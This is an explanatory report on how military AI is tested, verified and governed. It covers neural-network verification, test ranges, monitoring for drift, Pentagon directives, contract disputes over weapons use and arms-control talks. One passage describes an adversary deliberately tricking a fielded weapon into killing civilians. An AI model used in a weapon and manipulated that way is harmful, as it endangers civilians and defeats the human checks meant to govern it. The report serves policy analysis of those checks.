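Formal verification can cover every possible input within a stated range, including those between the test cases. Suppose a tiny network takes a number between 0 and 1 and has two nodes. One node passes the number on unchanged. The other subtracts it from 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two. A tester checking whether the output can exceed 1 could not try every input, but two cases cover the whole range. If the input is 0.5 or less, the sum is always 0.5. If it is more than 0.5, the second node gives zero and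 the sum is the input itself, which is at most 1. The output can therefore never exceed 1.

*Reluplex* describes a program of the same name that does this for larger networks. The program looks for an input that would break a stated rule, and if it can show that none exists, the rule holds. The researchers tried it on ACAS Xu, which was originally a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for much aviation hardware. Its developers had replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. Each also has 300 nodes that can be on or off, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The program avoids checking most of them because fixing about a tenth of the nodes often settles the rest.

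The program took about 11 hours of computing to prove two rules for 42 of the networks. Both rules state that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The program ran out of time on some other rules. For one network, it found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table, a fault that simulations had also shown. One of the rules was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the rule was wrong, so a proof is useful only if the rule is right.

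Verification programs have become much faster. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and the organizers of the 2025 competition allowed less than two minutes for each. However, three of the seven entrants gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, though one of the three relied on sampling rather than strict proofs. The organizers also found inputs that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because of rounding.

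Experts disagree about how large a network can be and still be verified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit at a few thousand nodes. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but tested only whether small changes to an image's pixels could change its label. The competition's vision transformers, which belong to the same family of networks as language models, had only about 70,000 weights and were right about 60 percent of the time on ordinary pictures. One set of problems involved a robot's camera moving by a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by 0.00025 degrees, whereas in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment a turn of about 8 degrees could be enough to cause an error.

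Language models are also hard to test because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a tester who can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every input to prove a claim about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. The paper addresses this by restricting the inputs to a set that a short rule can describe. A form with a few fixed fields might qualify, but a stream of intelligence reports would not.

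Even unlimited computing power would not produce a proof that a drone recognizes tanks, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a tank. The rules for ACAS Xu are about distances and angles, which an engineer can express as numbers. For image recognition, the usual substitute is to prove that small changes to a picture don't change its label, but this assumes that the original label was right. A network that labels a truck a tank could get a perfect score if it also labels every slightly altered picture of the truck a tank.

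Christensen and colleagues get around this problem for collision avoidance. They use simplified versions of the system, whose original table gives the right answer for every point on a grid of inputs. They compare the network with the whole table and store every disagreement in a small extra table. In flight, the software checks the extra table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed there. In their best designs, the network alone is right at 97 percent or more of the points, and the combination is right at all of them. The comparison does not cover situations between the points.

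The engineers know every point where the network is wrong, which is the most complete form of the error prediction Cummings asks for. To know this, they need a table of the right answers for every input beforehand. No such table exists for photographs of a battlefield, and if one did, the drone would have little need for a network because it could look up the answers.

### Test ranges and the need for real exposure

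Cummings wants physical test ranges because she sees a dilemma in trying out generative AI on the battlefield. The technology is too unreliable to control a weapon without close supervision, and combat may be too fast for anyone to supervise it. But she concedes that without battlefield trials, companies would take far longer to find its hidden failures, and she does not expect simulation to make up the difference.

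A range, where testers can put real vehicles in front of real sensors, would provide part of that experience safely. Testers could find that a sensor fails in dust or that a decoy works, which a simulator may get wrong. But range tests are slow, so they are better for finding faults than for proving that faults are rare. Cummings' group drove cars at an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times, which was enough to show that one system was unreliable. If that system had stopped the car in all of 200 independent runs, the group could have concluded, with 95 percent confidence, only that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 1.5 percent.

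Testers could also use a test range to check whether a simulator is reliable, by running the same few hundred encounters in both. If the software mislabels the same trucks in the simulator as on the range, testers have some reason to trust the simulator's results for thousands of similar encounters.

The people who run a test range also decide what happens there, so they may leave out the same things as a simulator's programmers. A separate team assigned to fool the weapon, and free to invent its own tricks, would help. But its members would still be guessing what an enemy might do, and they could not safely reproduce a panicking crowd. Test ranges therefore reduce Cummings' dilemma but don't remove it, because the weapon would still meet some situations for the first time in war.

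Reconnaissance flights could help test identification software if nobody acts on the labels it produces, but they work less well for testing software that chooses what to do next. A drone's decision to circle or move closer changes what it sees next and how the enemy reacts, so testers can't fully judge the decision unless the drone carries it out.

### Monitoring and results that expire

A test result applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network trained to recognize German traffic signs. It correctly identified 96 percent of the signs in German test pictures, 88 percent in Belgian ones and 82 percent in Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed sign types that don't exist in Germany. Its error rate was about five times as high in China as in Germany. Even a very large test that used only German pictures could have missed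 this difference.

Changing the model has a similar effect. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts generative AI with earlier military AI, which did one task and stayed fixed. If a company retrains its network, the 2,995 clean trials of the old version no longer prove anything about the new one, which may have lost an ability. Testers can rerun old recordings in a few hours, but they have to repeat the physical trials. At 100 trials a day, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes a month. If the company updates its model every month, each certificate will be out of date by about the time it is ready.

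Somebody therefore has to keep checking the system while it is in use. Levinson (2025), in *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, compares using generative AI without constant evaluation to driving through a thunderstorm at midnight without headlights. Before each decision, software can compare a picture with the training data and alert a person if the picture looks unfamiliar, or use semantic entropy to detect when a language model's answers vary in meaning. Other checks compare the system's past outputs with what people later found to be true.

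Suppose a drone's labels had an error rate of 1 percent in testing, and analysts check 400 labels every month. They should find about four errors a month, or about 12 if the rate rises to 3 percent, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage. If they raise the alarm at nine or more errors, they will raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of the months when the rate hasn't risen, and they will notice the rise to 3 percent about 85 percent of the time. This is useful for reconnaissance, where a month of bad labels may do little damage, but a weapon's wrong labels could kill people before the analysts notice the problem.

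The checkers also need to know which labels are correct. They can compare a label with a later, sharper photograph of the same truck, but a strike may destroy the truck before anyone can photograph it again. Monitoring is therefore weakest for decisions to strike, where errors matter most.

### Thirty years for drones and none for chatbots

Several of the dates in Cummings' comparison of development times are questionable.

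| Technology | Military development, according to Cummings | Commercial development, according to Cummings | What her dates leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones | 30 years, 1965 to 1995 | 8 years, 1998 to 2006 | American drones photographed China and North Vietnam from 1964 |
| Self-driving cars | 4 years of prize competitions | 6 years, 2009 to 2015 | The US military paid for self-driving research vehicles in the 1980s, and Waymo began charging passengers only in 2018 |
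| Generative AI | None | 6 years, 2014 to 2020 | The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017 |

Cummings treats the Predator's arrival in 1995 as the first military deployment of drones, but the United States had flown thousands of drone missions during the Vietnam War. Militaries used early models, lost many of them and built better ones, rather than keeping drones on test ranges for 30 years. The Predator entered service about a year and a half after its manufacturer won the contract in 1994, and it carried no missiles until 2001. The history of drones therefore supports gradual use, starting with reconnaissance, at least as well as it supports a long wait.

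In her account of generative AI, Cummings mistakenly writes that a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks made transformers possible. Those networks work in pairs, with one producing fake images and the other trained to detect them. The transformer came from research on machine translation. It helps a model weigh which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one, and it needs no second network to detect fakes.

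The correction doesn't weaken her argument that companies were in a hurry, because it shortens the time from the first transformer to GPT-3, which she counts as the first commercial language model, from six years to three. But the length depends on the starting point. A defender of the technology could start from the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy funded in the 1950s, and count more than 60 years.

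Cummings argues that engineers usually find out how a system fails in the middle stages of development, between research and finished product. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that readiness scales like the one she uses give an incomplete picture of AI systems, and quotes a national security commission that found older test methods "not sufficient" for them.

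Counting realistic trials and their failures would be more informative. The Pentagon planned the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects for July 2026, according to War on the Rocks, but it missed the deadline and has not reported on their status.

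## Testing requirements in law, military policy and contracts

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the US military to test autonomous weapons before using them. The Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires much of the testing that Cummings wants, but it sets no pass mark and exempts many weapons from its strictest review.

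### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. Testers of a tank-hunting drone would therefore have to try it against decoys and camouflaged tanks as well as clearly visible ones, and check that it doesn't search the next valley if it finds no tanks in its assigned one.

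Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and developers must show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. The directive also requires designers to use "appropriate" technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The word "appropriate" means an official could accept good records of a vision network's training data and tests, although a strict reading would exclude such a network because it has no readable rules.

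If developers change a weapon after its first operational tests, the directive also requires testers to check that its critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's operational test office directs this retesting and can require new tests of the whole system.

The directive sets no minimum reliability for weapons, though an under secretary is supposed to oversee research that would establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which explicitly does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A drone that misidentified one vehicle in a hundred could pass if the responsible officials found that acceptable. The directive includes neither Cummings' 2019 requirement that a weapon outperform people nor her 2025 requirement that someone predict its errors.

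### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must also approve some weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the under secretary responsible for research before development, and the one responsible for purchasing before service. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must confirm that it has gone through realistic tests and a legal review, that its operators have adequate training, and that somebody will monitor it for changes that could make it fail.

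Whether a weapon needs this approval depends mainly on who selects the target. The examples below apply the directive's definitions to weapons like those Cummings discusses.

| Weapon and use | Category in the directive | Senior approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise missile fired at a building that officers chose | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Missile that homes in on a particular group of tanks an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
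| Drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley | Autonomous | Required |
| Supervised system that shoots down rockets aimed at a base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required |

The tank-hunting drone needs approval because a model of tank is a general class of target, and the operator hasn't chosen particular vehicles. A weapon remains semi-autonomous even if its software finds, identifies and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. The drone that labels a truck a tank could therefore avoid senior approval, but not the testing requirements, if an operator had to confirm each strike, even with little information besides the label.

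The exemption for defending bases covers weapons like the Patriot. The exemption applies only if an operator can intervene, but the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had almost no time to do so.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among the directive's "significant loopholes". The waiver lifts only the review and leaves the testing section in force. More troubling, the review had apparently never been used in its first seven years. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or every one proposed was exempt. Either way, the public had no example from which to judge how strict the review was.

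### The belief that US policy requires a human in the loop

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does and Cummings repeats the claim in her 2025 paper. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't use it either.

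The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It says human judgment means that people are involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term when applied to human judgment, because the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

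Suppose a commander studies a valley, finds no sign of civilians, and sends a drone to attack any tanks it finds there within the next hour. Nobody approves the individual targets, but the commander has decided where, when and why to use force. This attack could satisfy the directive if the drone had passed its tests and the senior review. The arrangement resembles the strategic layer of Cummings' 2019 proposal, in which an official approves the target and the conditions beforehand. Her mistake makes American policy look stricter than it is, so correcting it strengthens her case for new rules.

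### The revision due in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

A week later, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could compress testing or limit commanders' judgment. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces. Ordinary accuracy tests would not measure this risk, because the enemy would choose the worst possible case. Gallego asked for answers by June 26, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

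The memorandum partly supports both sides of this argument. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to provide the most advanced models "without delay". But it also requires testing, and it defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is close to Cummings' concern about distribution shift. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. A separate plan for computing facilities was to include an AI test range, if Congress provided the money. The range could become the kind of facility Cummings has requested, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether it would have real vehicles and smoke or only computers.

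The deadline for the new directive was September 3. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing terms. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate*, published the week of the deadline, also treated the update as still to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the requirements described here are those of January 2023.

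CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, such as Maven. A broader definition could subject the whole chain to testing, including the database that supplies the targets. The Minab strike suggests this would be useful, since the missile itself apparently worked as designed.

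The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly and cheaply and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. If each drone costs little, there will be pressure to keep testing cheap too. But a cheap drone can kill the wrong people as easily as an expensive one, and the cost of testing it thoroughly depends on how rare errors must be.

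### The cuts to the test office

Cuts at the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation broadly support Cummings' statement that the US government has reduced its AI testing workforce. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons.

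The office oversees tests of all kinds of major weapons, so not everyone who left was an AI specialist. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, and the directive requires testing whether or not the office oversees a weapon, so the cuts didn't abolish testing. They did weaken an independent check on it, because the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programs and judges whether the results are good enough. A service that has spent years developing a drone has an interest in a favourable result, and there are now fewer outsiders to question that result.

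The office also has to direct retesting when a weapon changes, and companies update AI models much more often than older software. It would have to assess those models with half the staff.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress' audit office. Officials told the auditors that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage, tasks in which neural networks are particularly likely to encounter unfamiliar inputs.

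### What Congress has done

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to disclose what it does with autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 defense authorization act requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires notice of any waiver.

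These laws would make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the directive without Congress noticing, but they don't prevent it from weakening the directive or specify how many trials a weapon needs. Without the waiver notice, a waiver could remain secret until something went wrong.

Some members of Congress want to go further. By July 2026, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. This is an early step, since both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law. The House bill would go beyond disclosure by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, although it concerns individual attacks more than testing beforehand.

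### Anthropic's prohibition by contract

A company can also use its contract with the military to prohibit certain uses of its AI. Anthropic tried this with Claude, refusing to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the leading models at the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable.

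Anthropic's argument is much like Cummings' case for a moratorium, because it would no longer apply if the technology improved. But it restricts far fewer uses. Anthropic was willing to let Claude help analysts assess targets, which Cummings' paper would forbid even as an "assistive tool".

The Pentagon answered that it needed to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no wish to use Claude for the two things Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. It is reasonable to object to a private veto over government policy, especially if the supplier could withdraw its product in the middle of an operation. But suppliers of military equipment routinely state its limits. An aircraft manufacturer may warn that a wing could break above a certain speed, for example, and this is not regarded as interference in government policy. Anthropic's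 position on weapons was partly a limit of this kind, but its position on surveillance was more plainly a judgment about what governments should do.

The two sides could not agree, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this label for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or spy through. The label can also keep a company out of other contractors' military work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In June, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* still described an "ongoing feud".

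OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Under the terms OpenAI published, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control of every attack, so this restriction is weaker than it appears. The agreement also refers to the directive's testing requirements, which already applied. OpenAI's decision to run its models only in the cloud is a more practical limit, because it keeps them off the drones. However, a drone with a good data link could still receive instructions from a model in a distant data center.

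The June memorandum makes it harder for another company to do what Anthropic did. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade, materially modify or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web points out that a company couldn't withdraw a model on its own even if it had safety concerns. If its engineers discovered that a new kind of camouflage made the model unreliable, they would have to persuade the government to stop using it.

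The ban on unapproved changes does help testing, though, because it lets testers examine a new version before it replaces the one they tested.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it refers to repeated conduct, and agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. Still, companies that see what happened to Anthropic will probably think carefully before adding restrictions.

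A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a contractual prohibition works only if every capable supplier insists on the same terms or the government has its own reasons to accept them.

### Legal reviews and the Red Cross proposal

International law requires many governments to review new weapons but doesn't specify how to test them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a member country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies this requirement to autonomous weapons.

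A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in its intended use is unlawful, even if no treaty mentions it. The reviewer may approve a weapon with limits on its use. For example, a drone that recognizes warships reliably but confuses trucks with tanks might be lawful over the open sea and unlawful in a town.

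An Article 36 review of a drone that relies on a neural network depends on test data, because a lawyer can't tell from a description of how the drone should work how often it will mistake a farm truck for a tank. Yet Article 36 sets no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate, and it creates no international body to check the reviews. Each government reviews its own weapons and may keep the results secret.

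In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed stricter rules. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It also recommended limiting where, for how long and against what kinds of objects militaries could use the rest.

The Red Cross proposal resembles Cummings' 2025 test, but it concerns a weapon's effects, while hers concerns its software's errors. Suppose nobody can predict which ships a drone's network will misidentify, but its operators use it for ten minutes in an area of sea where they have confirmed that every ship is hostile. The drone's effects may be predictable enough to satisfy the Red Cross proposal, but Cummings' moratorium would still forbid it if the software were generative. The Red Cross approach lets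 commanders compensate for imperfect software by restricting its use, but only if they know what is in the area. It also leaves "sufficiently" undefined, so a treaty based on it would need an agreed testing method or years of practice to settle the meaning.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In November 2026, its members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, where many hoped to begin negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

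They did not get a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the wording changed. Løvold openly supports a treaty and blames both countries, although in this account the final objections came from Russia.

Most countries had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were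 gone.

The countries finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) calls the result a minimal consensus, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Talks in Geneva can continue, but either Russia or the United States can still veto a treaty there.

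Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as the countries behind the landmine treaty did in the 1990s. They could then write a strong testing requirement, but the governments that blocked the mandate in Geneva would probably not join. The United States has so far preferred a political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, but it isn't binding and each country judges its own compliance.

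### How civil regulators approve dangerous products

Cummings often contrasts weapons with civil technology, where companies face outside regulators and lawsuits. American practice varies widely by industry.

| Product | What someone must show before use | Who decides | Who may have to pay after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner | The manufacturer shows that the design meets detailed safety rules | The aviation regulator | The airline, and the manufacturer if the design was defective |
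| High-risk medical device | The manufacturer provides evidence, usually from clinical trials, that it is reasonably safe and effective | The Food and Drug Administration | The manufacturer in some cases, though approval blocks many lawsuits |
| Self-driving car | The company certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, and some states also require permits | The company, and the state where a permit is needed | The company or its insurer |
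| Autonomous weapon | The armed service shows test results and a legal review | Pentagon officials | Usually nobody, unless the government chooses to |

Aviation has the strictest numerical standard. A fault that would destroy an airliner should occur only about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could prove this by flying, because it would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years.

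Aviation engineers calculate risk from the failure rates of parts and provide backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. This calculation doesn't work for neural networks that make the same mistakes, as copies of one network do and different networks may. A weapons regulator could therefore adopt aviation's requirement for evidence more easily than its method of calculating risk.

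Medical regulation is less demanding for moderate-risk products. Manufacturers can often satisfy it by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and most medical devices that use AI have followed this route. The same route would be a poor model for weapons, because a new network can serve a similar purpose to an old one and still fail on different images.

The medical regulator handles frequent updates better. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make to its software and how it will test each one. Once the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A military could similarly approve routine retraining in advance, provided that the new version passed a fixed set of tests. It could still require a full review if the drone was to attack a new kind of target.

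Self-driving cars face the weakest federal testing requirements before use. US safety standards cover things like brakes and crash protection, but they don't require the software to pass a driving test. California partly fills this gap by requiring separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. The federal regulator mostly acts after problems appear, by investigating them and seeking recalls. The directive on autonomous weapons is stricter on paper, since it requires realistic tests before use. But outsiders learn far more about the cars, because crashes happen in public and companies have to report them.

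The risk of a lawsuit gives car companies another reason to look for faults. In August 2025, the Miami jury that heard Cummings testify found Tesla one-third responsible for the fatal 2019 crash, even though the driver had admitted to being distracted. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Weapons manufacturers have much more protection. An important part of it is a defence that stops lawsuits from succeeding, although Cummings describes the manufacturers as indemnified, which suggests that the government pays their damages. The Supreme Court set out this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he couldn't escape from his crashed helicopter. It ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,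 the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

Under the last condition, a manufacturer loses the defence if it hides a known fault, but it has little reason to search for unknown ones. Neural networks could also make the defence harder to use. If nobody can write down precisely how a network should recognize a tank, a court might doubt that the government approved "reasonably precise specifications" for that part of the weapon.

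Foreign civilians face a further obstacle, because US law bars many claims arising from combat. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1996, the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting liability.

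## Arguments for and against prohibiting AI that cannot be tested

No law or treaty keeps generative AI out of weapons until people can predict its errors, so Cummings has to argue for a new rule. Her 2025 paper doesn't set out the argument step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. Software should control lethal decisions only if people can predict when it will be wrong.
2. Nobody can yet predict when generative AI will be wrong.
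3. Human supervisors cannot catch enough of its errors to make up for this.
4. A prohibition would prevent more harm than it causes.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit generative AI from controlling lethal decisions until people can predict its errors.

Cummings doesn't state the fourth premise, but she needs it because the first three show only that an army would be wrong to use such a weapon. A prohibition might still be useless or do more damage than the weapon.

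Premise 2 is still mostly true. Researchers can detect some hallucinations and name some conditions that make them more likely, but not reliably enough for a weapon. Premise 3 is true of an operator who has a few seconds and sees only what the software displays, but often false of an analyst who has an afternoon and a recent photograph. Most of the objections are to premises 1 and 4.

### Whether a prohibition would slow useful innovation

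Cummings answers only one objection at length, that limits on a technology deprive society of jobs and a potentially useful tool. If they do, premise 4 is false. She calls this objection the most common reply to such limits.

With weapons, the useful tool might be one that spares civilians. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, Boulanin (2025) explains that older vision software detects separate objects, while a model trained on text, images and video can also describe how they relate. For example, it could suggest why people are running toward something. In theory, this could help a weapon recognize soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. But Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that a model trained on data from too few cultures could miss a gesture of surrender or mistake it for an attack.

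Cummings replies that research should continue, supported by a national program on hallucinations and by physical test ranges that would give developers some of the real-world exposure they need. This is a good answer for weapons, because companies that sell chatbots to civilians will keep improving them whether or not armies are allowed to put them in missiles. It is weaker for the other safety-critical systems she wants to include, such as hospital software, because the prohibition would remove their main customers. If nobody funds the program, her temporary prohibition could also become permanent.

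Generative AI can also help to build a weapon without being part of it. For example, a developer with too few pictures of tanks in fog might use a generative model to make more. Real pictures are slow to prepare because the people who label them may need security clearances and military expertise. Boulanin notes that researchers disagree about whether this works, and cites work by Cummings and Bauchwitz among the evidence that artificial pictures can make a network worse. A tester can check by training the network with and without the artificial pictures and comparing the results on real photographs. The generative model would be used only during development, so nobody would need to predict its errors in battle. A prohibition should allow this use, although a rule against any "influence" on a weapon might forbid it.

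### Rivals who do not comply

A country that obeys a prohibition could lose a war to one that ignores it. Cummings quotes a 2024 Foreign Affairs article in which Elbaum and Panter argue that AI should operate without "excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". They also say that human control is often "more nominal than real", which is close to her third premise. But they have much more confidence in the AI than she does, so they conclude that people should interfere less, while she concludes that the AI should be prohibited.

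According to *The War Narrative Has Changed* (2026), a senior defense official made a similar argument about contracts, telling Reuters that overly strict limits on AI could "threaten military missions" and that the Pentagon needed flexibility to keep up with China and Russia. Marks (2020), an AI researcher who has consulted for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, dismisses calls to ban lethal AI as foolish in light of history.

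But a rival's weapon is worth copying only if it works. A drone that misidentifies trucks as tanks may attack its own side's trucks. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, expects senior American officials to limit autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because an opaque model might escalate the conflict. It also expects better defenses against drones to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent. If the enemy can jam a drone's radio link, the drone has to continue the attack without a human operator or abandon it.

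This reply fails when a weapon is effective against the enemy and dangerous mainly to civilians. If a drone destroyed 95 of an enemy's 100 tanks and also hit 20 farm trucks, an army that refused to use it would lose an advantage. The case for refusing would have to be legal or moral, since the drone does what its commanders want.

Boulanin thinks a pause would be reasonable until somebody can properly evaluate generative AI's reliability, but expects the United States, China and Russia to reject the idea. Even if they agreed, they would doubt one another. States have used immature technology before when they thought it mattered enough. The Soviet Union launched satellites that it knew often failed, and Ukraine has relaxed its certification of new weapons during the war. These examples make a worldwide prohibition unlikely, but they don't show that a single country would be wrong to adopt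 one.

### Verifying compliance

Even if governments agreed on a prohibition, compliance would be hard to verify. Cummings argued in 2026 that a ban on AI in weapons is impractical because the same AI also runs civilian products. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare AI with nuclear missiles in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No such measurement exists for a drone, whose owner could replace a permitted vision network with a forbidden language model overnight by updating the software.

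Inspectors could ask to examine a drone's software to check whether it complied, but they might also learn how to defeat the drone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same problem in the nuclear talks of 1963. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections, which also offered opportunities for spying. The Soviet Union proposed three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. He is writing about monitoring AI training, but the warning also applies to weapons.

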